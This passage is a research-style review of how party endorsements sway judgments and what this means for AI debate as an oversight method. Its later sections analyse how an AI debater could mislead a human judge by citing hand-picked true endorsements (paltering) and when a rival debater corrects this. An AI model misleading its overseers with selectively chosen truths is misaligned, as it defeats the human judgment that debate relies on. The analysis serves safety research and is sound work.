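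People probably understand the major parties better than they understand interest groups. *Missing the Party* (Heit and Nicholson, 2016) showed American adults nine profiles of invented voters, which gave each voter's race, sex, number of children and views on government services and abortion, but not their party. One group of 289 participants estimated the probability that each voter was a Democrat, and the researchers compared these estimates with probabilities calculated from a national survey.

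The participants' average estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the calculated probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging cancels out people's separate errors, so individuals did less well, with a mean correlation of 0.62. This was higher among people with more political knowledge. The individual figure is the relevant one when a single judge decides a debate. The profiles also used issues on which the American parties famously differ, such as abortion, and a judge may know much less about either party's position on hospital prices.

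### A good cue that people under-use

Critics of shortcuts usually worry that people rely on party cues too much, but some researchers have asked whether people rely on them too little. They use a standard called ecological rationality, meaning how well a rule of thumb suits the setting in which someone uses it. Lee, Santoso and Stevenson, in *Heuristic Inference and the Left-Right*, define a good heuristic as one that best combines low effort, simplicity and accuracy in a given setting. In their example, a Westerner is asked whether Delhi or Gwalior is the bigger city. She has heard only of Delhi, picks it, and is right, because Western media mention large foreign cities more often. The same rule wouldn't help her judge which city is closer to Mumbai.

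An experiment published in *Behavioural Public Policy* in 2023 applied this standard to party cues. The researchers recruited 72 American state legislators and 408 members of the public from an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant predicted how six randomly chosen members of the US House of Representatives had voted on five prominent bills from 2019 and 2020, making 30 predictions. The parties had split on four of the bills, but most members of both had supported the fifth, a coronavirus relief package called the CARES Act.

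Participants did not see the representatives' names. One group saw only each representative's party, a second also saw the representative's sex and whether they were in their first term, and a third saw all of this plus region, religion, ethnicity and military service. The researchers checked all seven cues against the voting records of the whole House. Party predicted votes on the four divisive bills very well, and the other six cues added little beyond it.

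Someone could therefore have predicted almost every vote by assuming that representatives vote with their party on the divisive bills and that everyone supports the CARES Act. In repeated random samples of six representatives, this rule averaged 29.5 correct predictions out of 30.

| Cues shown | Legislators correct | Public correct |
|---|---|---|
| Party only | 95% | 62% |
| Party and two others | 91% | 59% |
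| Party and six others | 80% | 60% |

Guessing would have produced about 50%. Even the most politically attentive tenth of the public got only 62% right overall, and 53% when they saw only the party. Legislators did far better, but they became less accurate as the irrelevant facts accumulated. The researchers suggest that these facts distracted the legislators, or that the legislators gave every cue equal weight. So when people rely less on a party cue after receiving other information, they may not be judging more carefully.

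The researchers conclude that party was a valid cue and that the public would have predicted better by relying on it more. However, the public rated party's usefulness at 4.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 among legislators, so they did recognise that party mattered. The public also rated the irrelevant facts above the middle of the scale, while legislators rated them near the bottom.

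Participants learned each representative's party but had to work out for themselves which party had backed each bill. Someone who trusted the party cue completely but had the parties' positions backwards would have got the divisive bills wrong. So the experiment can't separate distrust of the cue from ignorance of the parties' positions.

There are other reasons for caution. Only about 1% of the legislators invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the task. The bills were famous and easy to describe. Most importantly, the task was to predict votes, which have a known answer, and correctly predicting that every member of Party A will support a bill doesn't show that the bill is good.

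### Which judges gain, and on what question

A debater who says "Party A supports this bill" gives the judge a fact that the public had to supply for themselves in the 2023 experiment. If the task is to predict how Party A's members will vote, that fact should let almost any judge do nearly as well as the legislators, as long as the party votes together.

A judge needs some background knowledge of the party to tell from its endorsement whether a bill serves her own values. Sophisticated voters tend to have this knowledge, and they were the ones who gained from endorsements in the mock elections. A judge without it may do worse by following the endorsement than by ignoring it.

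In Boudreau's maths experiments, unskilled students also gained from an endorser with clear incentives, which suggests that this disadvantage is avoidable. Those students needed no political knowledge, because the endorser's incentives told them whether to trust him. A novice judging a political debate has to work out for herself whether to trust the party, and Broockman and colleagues show how easily she could get it wrong. She might gain much more from the endorsement if someone also told her how Party A had voted on earlier bills that she understands.

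A party endorsement misleads even a knowledgeable judge when the case is unusual. If Party A backs the hospital bill as part of a deal, or if the bill departs from what the party normally supports, her knowledge of the party will lead her to assume provisions that are not there. Attentive citizens made a similar mistake when they credited senators with votes they never cast. She can avoid this by checking what the bill says, but that takes some of the effort the endorsement was supposed to save.

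She can learn much less from these studies about whether the bill would lower hospital prices. The political experiments and surveys scored people on predicting votes or choosing in line with their own preferences, not on predicting what a policy would do. Boudreau's endorsers could improve accuracy on a factual question because they knew the answers to the maths problems, but Party A may not know how the bill would affect hospital prices.

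## Do endorsements displace judgment, or do people draw reasonable inferences from them?

Studies of accuracy can show whether people who follow an endorsement choose well, but not why they follow it. A supporter of Party A who hears that her party backs the hospital bill may infer that the bill probably suits her. Or she may stop asking whether it does because she wants to agree with her party. In an AI debate, a judge who made that inference should change her mind if the opposing debater produces better evidence, but a judge who wants to agree with her party may not.

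### The displacement view, step by step

The displacement view comes from research on how groups influence their members. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People feel attached to a party much as they do to other groups. According to *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias*, there is growing evidence that this attachment forms early in life, passes from one generation to the next and survives large changes in a person's surroundings.
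2. It is distressing to disagree with a group one feels attached to, so supporters have a motive to take their party's side.
3. Most policies have many features and touch on several values, so a supporter can usually find a reading of the policy that makes her party look right.
4. She therefore ends up with her party's position almost whatever the policy does, and believes she got there by considering the policy.

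Psychologists call the process in the third step motivated reasoning, in which people handle evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want, in this case the one their party favours.

*Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, is the best-known test of this view. Cohen imagines a Republican who learns that other Republicans support a government job training programme. She will think of it as teaching people useful skills, but if she had learned that they opposed it, she might have seen it as giving money away. Cohen expects party influence to be weaker when a policy's merits and moral meaning are already clear, as with abortion, or when the matter has nothing to do with the party, as with kitchenware.

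Cohen writes that people can safely assume that members of their group share their moral outlook, at least on issues relevant to the group, and the shortcut view depends on the same assumption. The two views disagree, in particular, about whether a supporter would still follow her party after learning that the policy was bad by her own standards.

### Cohen's welfare experiments

For his first study, Cohen recruited 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students, supposedly to test their memory for current events. Each read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan, which was either generous or harsh. The generous plan would give a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps and two years of college tuition. The harsh plan would give the same family $250 a month and partial medical insurance, with a lifetime limit of 18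 months. No existing programme was more generous than the generous plan or harsher than the harsh one. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

The students then rated the plan from 1 to 7. Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. The content of the plan had no detectable direct effect on either group's ratings. Nearly all the students accurately remembered both the benefits and the parties' positions, so they had not just skimmed the report. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow parties only when they lack information.

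A scale from 1 to 7 covers six points, so the party labels moved liberals by 39% of the scale and conservatives by 47%, an average of 43%. Bullock later converted the results of all Cohen's studies, which had between 28 and 79 participants each, to the same measure. Swapping the party labels moved attitudes by 25 to 43% of the scale. Changing the policy also moved them, but by less, 15 to 21%.

Cohen also asked the students what had shaped their opinions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at only 3.25. Across the four studies, participants denied that their party had influenced them but expected it to influence other people, especially their opponents. So an AI developer can't find out whether an endorsement swayed a judge just by asking her.

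His fourth study found that the labels affected participants' attitudes by changing what they assumed the policy would be like in practice and which moral values they thought it served.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from it. Cohen chose students with strong views on both party and welfare, who are not typical citizens. The party labels also came with arguments. When Democrats backed the plan, the report quoted a Democrat on easing the financial burden of the poor and a Republican on the cost. When Republicans backed it, a Republican praised it for providing enough coverage without weakening the work ethic, and a Democrat called it a "band-aid". These quotations told readers something about the plan's likely effects, so they may explain some of the apparent effect of the labels.

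### Following a leader in either direction

Students reading about an invented welfare plan might also behave differently from adults thinking about real politics. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could test real positions because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues during his presidential campaign. These issues included abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology*). A control group gave opinions on the issues without any mention of Trump. Others first read that he supported a position, such as a minimum wage of over $10 an hour, and then gave their own view.

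Some Republicans followed Trump whichever position he took. The most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives, and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideological principle does.

The shortcut view has the most trouble explaining the self-described conservatives. If a leader backs liberal and conservative policies alike, his support reveals little about whether a policy is conservative, so conservatives who used his endorsement only to judge that should hardly have changed their views. They might still have trusted him to know which policies work, whether liberal or conservative. The shortcut view more easily explains the people with little political knowledge, since they had the most to learn from a cue. BYU News notes that few party leaders contradict themselves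 so freely, so the findings may not apply well to parties with a settled programme.

*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, found similar evidence by using two structural reforms in Finland as a natural experiment. Citizens typically favour welfare policies, yet voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms that their preferred parties initiated. The researchers offer this as one reason governing parties often lose few votes when they cut welfare.

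Supporters do not follow their party on every issue, though. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* reports a survey that questioned the same people twice. Party cues were less likely to move them on issues they had already called important, particularly when the cue went against the party's usual position. A judge who cares deeply about hospital prices may therefore be harder to sway with Party A's endorsement than one who has never thought about them.

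### Why the same shift fits both views

All of these results are compatible with people drawing reasonable inferences from endorsements. For example, someone who hears that the environmental group Greenpeace opposes a policy may infer that the policy would harm the environment (*How interest groups influence public opinion*). A supporter of Party A can reason the same way from her party's endorsement.

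Even support for Cohen's harsh welfare plan could come from inference. Suppose a liberal reads its terms and thinks there is only a 20% chance that it serves her values. To become 75% confident, she would need an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 12, which would raise her odds from 0.25 to 3. Few endorsements are that strong, but those that go against a party's known leaning carry the most weight, and 95% of House Democrats would hardly ever support so harsh a plan unless they saw something in it that she had missed. This does not show that the students reasoned this way.

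The average change in opinion alone can't show whether people drew reasonable inferences from an endorsement or let it displace their judgment. Imagine 100 supporters of Party A who all rate the hospital bill 50 out of 100 before they hear of the endorsement. If they all treat the endorsement as moderate evidence and move to 73, the average is 73. The average is also 73 if 46 loyalists stop reasoning and jump to 100 while the other 54 ignore the endorsement.

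In 2020 the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this criticism of experiments on politically motivated reasoning in general. Experimenters typically attribute the same information to a party the reader favours or one she opposes, and explain any difference in reactions by her motives. That inference is valid only if the label changes nothing but her motives. But the label also changes what she has reason to believe, because she may think one party more honest or better informed than the other, or know more about its aims. Randomisation shows that the label caused the difference in reactions, but not whether it did so through her motives or her beliefs.

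Partisan differences in how people judge arguments may come from their prior beliefs rather than from party loyalty. Earlier work had found that people who are more willing and able to deliberate are more divided by party in how they judge arguments about climate change, so they seemed to be using their reasoning to defend their party. *Reasoning about climate change* reproduced the pattern, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for what participants already believed about the climate. The more deliberative participants were checking arguments against their existing beliefs, which differ between Democrats and Republicans. Anyone following Bayes' rule would also give weight to their existing beliefs.

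The political scientist Anthony Fowler applied the argument to elections in "Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?" (2020). He found no compelling evidence that partisanship is an arbitrary attachment that acts on voters like a drug, a view he attributed to many of his colleagues. A Republican who votes for a Republican may be loyal or may simply prefer Republican policies, and most tests can't separate the two. The realignment of the American South offers a partial test. Many white voters there left the Democrats over several decades as the parties' positions changed, which Fowler took as a sign that policy mattered more than loyalty. His own survey experiments with hypothetical candidates, some of whom broke with their party's usual positions, led him to the same conclusion.

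Steven Rogers, replying in the same journal, accepted part of this but objected that party can influence a vote indirectly. Suppose a voter opposes price rules for hospitals only because her party told her to, and then votes for the candidate who opposes them. She looks like a policy voter because her vote matches her opinion, but the opinion came from her party. Rogers also re-examined the southern realignment and the hypothetical candidates, allowing for politicians' decisions and the more complicated information real voters face. He found that voters responded less to policy than Fowler had estimated.

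In an AI debate, a party endorsement can influence the verdict indirectly. A judge may sincerely explain her verdict on a bill entirely in terms of hospital prices and patients' rights, even though the endorsement she heard in the first round determined which arguments about prices she found convincing. Her explanation would not show whether she had judged the bill or the party.

### What each view predicts

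Both views predict a shift, so experimenters have to change something else and see whether the shift grows or shrinks. The table lists the main tests. In places, the shortcut view makes two slightly different predictions, depending on whether an endorsement is seen as a way to save effort or as evidence that even a hard-working judge would use.

| What the experimenter changes | If supporters draw inferences from the endorsement | If loyalty to the party moves them |
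|---|---|---|
| Gives more policy information | The endorsement matters less, because it adds less to what they know | It matters as much as before, unless the facts leave no room for a friendly reading |
| Makes people think harder without giving them new facts | It matters less if it mainly saved effort; otherwise little changes | It matters as much or more, because effort helps people defend their side |
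| Compares better and worse thinkers | Worse thinkers follow more, if the endorsement mainly saves effort | Better thinkers follow as much or more |
| Gives a reason to doubt the party's motives | It matters less, especially if the position is out of character | Supporters dismiss the accusation or explain it away |
| Adds that the rival party also backs the bill | Support rises, because a surprising endorsement is strong evidence | Support falls, because the party seems to have compromised |

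### More policy information

Bullock's 2011 experiments, which had 2,473 and 3,713 adult participants, varied both what a policy did and which parties supported it. When people had policy information, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did. Party cues also did not seem to stop people from thinking about the policy, contrary to the displacement view. Bullock argued that voters can use policy information when they have it, but he did not conclude that they usually judge policies well, since most people know very little about most policies.

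Bullock's result is hard to reconcile with Cohen's first study, where students knew the terms of the plan and still followed their parties. The samples may explain much of the difference. Bullock studied thousands of adults, while Cohen studied a few dozen students who had declared strong partisan feelings. The quotations in Cohen's reports also reinforced his party labels.

Earlier studies of information and party influence had produced mixed results, so Tappin and McKay tested the causal link more directly in two experiments. Exposure to policy information weakened the influence of party cues. The size of the effect varied by issue, according to *Policy over party*, a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research.

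Information about who pays a tax can weaken the influence of party endorsements. In a study of taxes that the political scientists Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix described in an article for LSE (2019), party cues had less influence on a policy whose ideological direction was plain than on one where it was unclear. The unclear case was a choice between sales taxes and income taxes. Democrats would follow their party to either side until they learned, from one sentence, that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. After that, their party had less influence on them.

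This seems to support the shortcut view, but loyalists could behave in the same way. Cohen's theory holds that party influence requires a policy open to more than one reading, and learning that a tax falls mainly on the poor rules out some readings a Democrat could accept. The NOMIS Foundation also reports the researchers' caution that some people may use the details of a policy to judge it, while others may use them to work out which position their group would want them to take. A Democrat who learns that a tax is regressive could therefore be judging the tax or inferring where Democrats ought to stand.

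So the information tests are evidence against the strongest form of the displacement view, in which content stops mattering once people know the party's position. They are much weaker evidence about why people follow an endorsement when they know little else.

### Harder thinking and better thinkers

Another way to distinguish between the views is to vary how much people think. If endorsements work mainly by saving effort, people who think harder should rely on them less. Tappin and McKay found that getting people to think harder did not by itself weaken the influence of party cues.

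The finding that effort made no difference counts against the popular view that people follow parties because they are lazy. It is weaker evidence on whether following them is reasonable. A judge who knows only that Party A backs the hospital bill has one piece of evidence, and thinking about it longer doesn't change its likelihood ratio. If the right response was to move from 50% to 73%, she should still be at 73% after reflection. A loyal supporter would also stay where she was, so the finding doesn't distinguish loyalty from reasonable inference. Thinking harder helps when there is more to think about, which may be why information did make a difference.

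In a 2013 study, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues timed people as they gave opinions on policies. People who saw a party cue took longer to answer, both among students and in a nationally representative sample. If the cue had saved them effort, they should have answered faster. Petersen and colleagues interpreted the extra time as people constructing arguments for the party's position, which is what the displacement view predicts.

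However, response times don't show what people are thinking about. A voter who hears that her party backs a bill she instinctively dislikes has two conflicting pieces of evidence, and weighing them takes time even if she has no wish to defend anyone. The finding still weakens the idea that people adopt their party's position without further thought.

Another test is whether people who are more able or inclined to think rely less on party cues. In 2020 Bert Bakker, Yphtach Lelkes and Ariel Malka compared the predictions of two theories. The bounded rationality theory holds that people use party cues because they have limited time and mental resources, so those least able or inclined to think should follow the cues most. The expressive utility theory holds that people get satisfaction from standing with their party, so being good at reasoning gives them no reason to stop following its cues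 and may even help them justify doing so. Later work on partisan influence cites the study as support for this second, identity-based explanation.

Other evidence also suggests that a person's thinking style matters little here. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four experiments, each with more than 1,200 participants. Liberals and conservatives differed in cognitive style, as earlier studies had found, but they responded to party cues in much the same way in two samples matched to the American population and on most measures of ideology in a representative sample. Conservatives followed cues more in one convenience sample. If a reflective style protected people from party influence, we would expect the more reflective side to have followed its party less.

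All this makes it unlikely that reliance on endorsements is a fault of careless or unintelligent people. Two explanations remain. Able people may follow their party because they are good at defending it, or because following it is a reasonable response to what they know.

### Reasons to distrust the party

A better test changes how strong the endorsement is as evidence without changing the supporter's loyalty to the party. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) did this by suggesting to people that lobbyists had influenced their party.

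His first three experiments included 1,013, 1,582 and 2,460 American partisans. In the first, they read about a plan to hand air traffic control to a private non-profit body, and in the other two about a change in state sales and income taxes. One group saw arguments from unnamed supporters and opponents. A second group learned that their own party supported the policy and the other party opposed it. A third group learned this and also read an accusation, for example that companies set to benefit had given money to legislators from their party who were writing the policy.

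We would expect loyalists to reject or excuse an accusation that casts doubt on whether their party was pursuing the goals they share. People who use endorsements as evidence would instead follow the party less. In the three experiments combined, the party's support raised approval of the policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The accusation cut that increase roughly in half, which is about what one would expect if people took it as a moderate reason for doubt.

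The hospital bill example shows why halving is a reasonable response. Suppose the judge knows that Party A endorses 80% of the bills that serve her values and 30% of the others. She then learns that there is a one-in-three chance that lobbyists would have secured its support whatever the bill was like. Given that chance, Party A would endorse about 87% of the bills that serve her values and 53% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.63, so the endorsement should raise her probability that the bill serves her values from 50% to 62% instead of 73%.

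Other parts of the results fit the shortcut view less well. If supporters worry about being misled, a friendly lobbyist should trouble them less than a hostile one, because its influence suggests the policy still favours their side. Robison varied the lobbyist in the third experiment and found that friendly lobbyists did not reassure supporters of either party much. Among Republicans, the effect of the party's support fell by 12 points when companies had lobbied and by 8 points when labour unions had, although Republicans trust companies more than Democrats do. Among Democrats, it fell by 5 points when unions had lobbied.

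People also seem to have punished the party without thinking worse of the policy. In the third experiment, party support led participants to expect better results from the tax change, such as economic growth and lower unemployment. The accusation barely changed these expectations, but it reduced support for the policy. Robison explains this with a third theory, in which people are "wary cooperators" who want to work with their group but refuse to be taken advantage of by self-serving leaders, even if they lose something by refusing. Such people would give an endorsement less weight because they disliked how the party came to it, which is neither loyalty nor an inference about what the policy does.

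Robison's fourth experiment, with 1,027 people in September 2020, reused the materials of the second but did not replicate its result. The party's support raised approval by 12 points on its own and by 10 with the accusation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Robison suggests that the presidential campaign, then at its height, may have made people more eager to defend their side. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result. Across all four experiments, the party's support raised approval by 8 points on its own and by 4 with the accusation. Robison argues against discarding either the three successes or the one failure.

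Swapping party labels moved Cohen's students by up to 43% of the scale, but that compares a party's support with its opposition. Robison compared support with silence, which should produce a shift about half as large. Robison's 8 points is still far below half of Cohen's figure, and the adults in Robison's samples were more like the people who might judge a debate.

In two of the experiments, Robison also told some participants the opposite, that the party had consulted experts and the public before choosing its position. That generally made the endorsement more persuasive. If people followed their party out of loyalty alone, how the party reached its decision shouldn't matter much.

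### When the other side agrees

The two views conflict most clearly when the rival party supports a bill. Suppose the judge leans towards Party A, which wrote the hospital bill, and then learns that Party B supports it too. If she cares mostly about her side winning, Party B's support is a bad sign, because it suggests Party A gave something away. But if she is learning from endorsements, it is a very good sign, because Party B usually dislikes this kind of bill.

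*Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024) tested these predictions with experiments embedded in representative surveys, and the results supported the second. The party's supporters treated unexpected agreement from the other party as evidence of quality.

Cohen found something similar in his first study, though he had not predicted it. Whatever their own politics, students rated a welfare plan higher when it ran against the leanings of the party backing it. With Republican support, the generous plan was rated 4.94 and the harsh plan 3.70. With Democratic support, the harsh plan was rated 4.59 and the generous plan 3.88, although this second gap was only marginally significant. Cohen suggested that people may like moderates, may look harder at messages that surprise them, or may trust speakers who go against their apparent bias. The last of these is a reasonable inference, and it may have occurred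 in the experiment that people most often cite as proof that party labels replace inference.

### How both can be true

Neither view easily explains the evidence on its own. If loyalty alone moved people, policy facts and stories about lobbying should have made little difference, and support from the rival party should have counted against a policy. If people were only drawing inferences, self-described conservatives should not have followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position, and Republicans should have been less troubled by lobbying from companies.

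These results fit a mixture of displaced judgment and reasonable inference better than either alone. The simplest possibility is that people differ in how they use endorsements. Barber and Pope's findings suggest this, since both strong Republicans and people with little political knowledge followed Trump, perhaps for different reasons. Robison also found a difference between groups. The accusation changed Republicans' view of what the tax change would do and made it seem further from their own position. Democrats also became less willing to follow their party, but their view of the policy hardly changed. Robison treats this difference as a lead for later research because he had not planned the comparison in advance.

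A judge can also draw a reasonable inference from an endorsement and be biased by it at the same time. Suppose Party A's record justifies a likelihood ratio of 1.63 for its endorsement, which should move the judge from 50% to 62%. She also likes agreeing with her party, and this multiplies her odds by another 1.63 without giving her any evidence. She ends at 73%, the same place she would reach by applying Bayes' rule to an endorsement with a ratio of 2.67. Nobody could tell from her verdict that nearly half of her movement had no basis in evidence.

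Now suppose the opposing debater explains the bill so thoroughly that Party A's position tells the judge nothing new. The endorsement's proper ratio falls to 1, but her fondness for the party remains, so the endorsement still raises her estimate by 12 points. An experimenter would see information cut the endorsement's effect from 23 points to 12 and might conclude that the judge used evidence well. That conclusion would fit the 11 points that disappeared. The remaining 12 could come from loyalty, but a judge with no loyalty could show the same effect if she understood only part of the explanation and sensibly kept relying on the party for the rest.

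An experimenter would have to know how much the endorsement was worth as evidence to each of those two judges to tell them apart. That depends on the party's record and on each judge's own values. The studies above did not measure this. Robison came closest by lowering the endorsement's value and seeing whether people noticed, but he could only compare the direction of the change with each theory's prediction. The studies also tested endorsements one at a time, and the experimenter chose which ones people saw.

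## What changes when an AI debater chooses which endorsements to cite?

Unlike the experimenters who chose those endorsements, an AI debater has a stake in what people conclude, so it will cite the endorsements that help it win. The main safeguard in AI debate is supposed to be the other debater. Irving and colleagues rest their method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they expect both debaters to end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a false statement gives the opponent an easy point. They add that experiments are needed to test whether the claim holds in a given setting.

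The claim doesn't settle what happens when a debater truthfully says "Party A supports this bill", because the opponent has no lie to refute. The judge can still make a selection error, by treating a hand-picked endorsement as if it had been drawn at random, or a weighting error, by giving a true endorsement more influence than its value as evidence warrants. Telling the judge to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing" prevents neither error, because the endorsement is true and she decides how useful it is.

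### One endorsement out of five

Suppose five bodies within Party A take positions on bills: its leadership, legislators, policy committee, mayors' association and youth wing. Each independently endorses a good bill, meaning one that serves the judge's values, with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The judge starts out 50% confident that a hospital bill is good. The debater arguing for the bill may cite one endorsement and tells her that the mayors' association supports it.

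If someone had picked the mayors at random, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and she should raise her estimate to 60%. But the debater looked for a body that had endorsed the bill, and it would have named another if the mayors had refused. She has therefore learned only that at least one of the five endorsed it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, for a good bill and 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, for a bad one. The ratio is only 1.07, so she should raise her estimate to about 52%, and raising it to 60% would be a selection error.

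A cited endorsement is weaker evidence when the debater has more bodies to choose from. With ten bodies, at least one will endorse even a bad bill 99.4% of the time, so the citation should barely change the judge's view of the bill.

Surprising endorsements are especially easy to abuse because they are such strong evidence when nobody has selected them. Suppose Party B has 40 legislators, and each independently backs 10% of the regulatory bills that serve the judge's values and 5% of those that don't. One legislator's support has a likelihood ratio of 2, so if the judge had picked that legislator in advance, it would raise her confidence that the bill serves her values from 50% to 67%. But a debater who can search all 40 will find a supporter for 99% of the good bills and 87% of the bad ones, so hearing "Even a member of Party B supports this bill" should raise her confidence only to 53%.

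The opponent can correct the error by revealing what the other bodies did. If only the mayors endorsed the hospital bill, the judge should compare the probability that a good bill gets exactly one endorsement, 7.7%, with the probability that a bad one does, 25.9%. The ratio is 0.30, so her probability that the bill is good should fall to about 23%. The table gives the probability she should reach for each possible number of endorsements.

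| Bodies endorsing | Probability if the bill is good | Probability if the bill is bad | Judge should move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | 8% | 26% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 35% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 23% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 8% | 77% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 88% |

If half of all bills are good and the judge sees the full count of endorsements, she rules correctly 68% of the time by following the majority of the five bodies. Following one randomly chosen body would make her right 60% of the time. If she hears only from the debater arguing for the bill and believes any endorsement it cites, she is right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

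### Do people fall for selected truths?

People can be badly misled by a speaker who says nothing false. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) studied paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering actively encourages a mistaken belief, whereas lying by omission lets it stand.

In one of their experiments, 80 students played the owners of a piece of land. The land was worth $36–44 million to someone building ordinary homes and more than $60 million to a commercial developer. Each student negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the experimenters and planning a commercial development. When the students asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth and some claimed they would build homes. The rest paltered, giving true replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

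Afterwards, 92% of the students who had heard the truth believed that the buyer planned a commercial development, compared with 8% after a palter and 3% after a lie. On average, students would accept $53.6 million after hearing the truth, $46.5 million after a palter and $45.2 million after a lie. The difference between the last two averages was too small to distinguish from chance. The students trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth.

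One co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations about the data in some of her other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data in this paper, three of the four other authors say she did not help collect the data for the land experiment, and the fourth did not know. The three say she was involved only in collecting data for a separate survey of executives.

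"Party A's mayors' association endorses this bill" could mislead a judge in the same way if the rest of the party has refused to support it. The statement is true, but the judge could conclude from it that Party A supports the bill.

Penalising false statements doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. In another experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people recruited online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some could either admit this or claim that the car had never had problems. Others could either admit it or boast, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and the boast a 60% chance, yet 71% of those offered the boast used it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. An AI debater may have no conscience that makes it prefer misleading truths to lies, but if its developer penalises only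 false statements, it can still mislead without penalty by choosing which true statements to make.

Once the students in the land experiment learned the truth, they thought much less of the buyers who had paltered and were less willing to deal with them again. This penalty would be weaker in AI debate. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as a separate game, so a judge who catches a debater misleading her can rule against it in that debate but can't refuse to deal with it next time. However, unlike the land negotiation, a debate has an opponent who gains by exposing the trick at once.

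### When an opponent brings out the rest

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when rivals who can prove their claims will reveal all the relevant facts. They found that a decision maker may need only one speaker if she knows what he wants and which facts matter, and reasons well about his strategy.

For example, suppose the debater may cite as many endorsements as it likes, and the judge knows that there are five bodies and that the debater has checked them all. If it mentions only the mayors, she can infer that the other four refused, and reach 23% without hearing from anyone else.

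This inference fails if the debater may not have checked all five bodies. Suppose it is equally likely to have checked all five or just one, picked at random, and that in the second case it mentions the body only if it endorsed the bill. A debater that has checked all five rarely finds exactly one endorsement, so when the judge hears of only one, there is about a 75% chance that the debater checked a single body and a 25% chance that it is hiding four refusals. The first case would justify 60% confidence and the second 23%, so her confidence should be about 51%. She could ask the debater whether it checked the others, but it would have a reason to say it hadn't.

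Competition helps more when the judge can't reason like this. Milgrom and Roberts found that rivalry is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker, but that it can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition for full disclosure, which is that some speaker must want the truth known, whatever it is.

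Two debaters with opposite goals meet that condition in the five-body example. If the judge favours the bill more than the full count warrants, its opponent gains by revealing the count, and if she favours it less, its supporter does. The judge doesn't need to know how many bodies there are or suspect either debater of anything.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits offers some evidence that this can work. The liar could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to reveal, and the honest player still won most of the games.

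This works only if the debaters reveal the full count, and they might cite only selected examples. Suppose one cites the mayors, who endorsed the bill, and the other cites the youth wing, which didn't. The judge would then know only that the five bodies disagreed. Such disagreement is equally likely for good and bad bills, so she should stay at 50%, even if four of the five had endorsed the bill and the full count would have justified 77%.

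The result also depends on what the debaters know. According to Kartik, Lee and Suen's *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), most earlier models of rival speakers, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assume that all informed speakers have the same information. Two copies of one AI system with the same search tools come close to meeting this assumption. But if only one finds the youth wing's statement, the other can't correct a misleading use of it.

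Disclosure must also place little burden on the speaker. Kartik and colleagues studied speakers who can hide evidence but can't falsify it, and for whom revealing it is a burden. A speaker with moderately good evidence expects the other speaker's disclosures to move the decision maker, on average, closer to his own view. He therefore gains less from revealing his evidence and stays silent more often. This can leave the decision maker worse off with two opposed speakers than with one. If hiding evidence is the burden instead, an extra speaker always helps the decision maker.

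In a debate, disclosing endorsements takes up space. A debater with 100 words who uses 40 of them to list the positions of five party bodies has 60 left for hospital prices. In Kartik and colleagues' model, speakers lose something simply by disclosing. A word limit works a little differently, but it gives a debater a similar reason to leave the count incomplete.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can reduce disclosure when each speaker can reveal facts only about itself. In their example, two drug companies each do better by keeping quiet about their own drug, whatever the other does. If they could also reveal facts about each other's drugs, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Public endorsements suit debate well here because either debater can cite any of them. But the model also assumes that no speaker can drown out the others with useless messages, and that assumption is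 less safe when the speakers are language models.

### When the judge gives a true endorsement too much weight

A judge who knows every party's position can still overreact to them. Suppose the judge leans towards Party A, and its leadership's endorsement of a bill has moved her from 50% to 73%, the correct response to a likelihood ratio of 2.67. The opposing debater truthfully replies, "Party B opposes it," meaning this as a reason to doubt the bill, but the judge may take it as a reason to like it.

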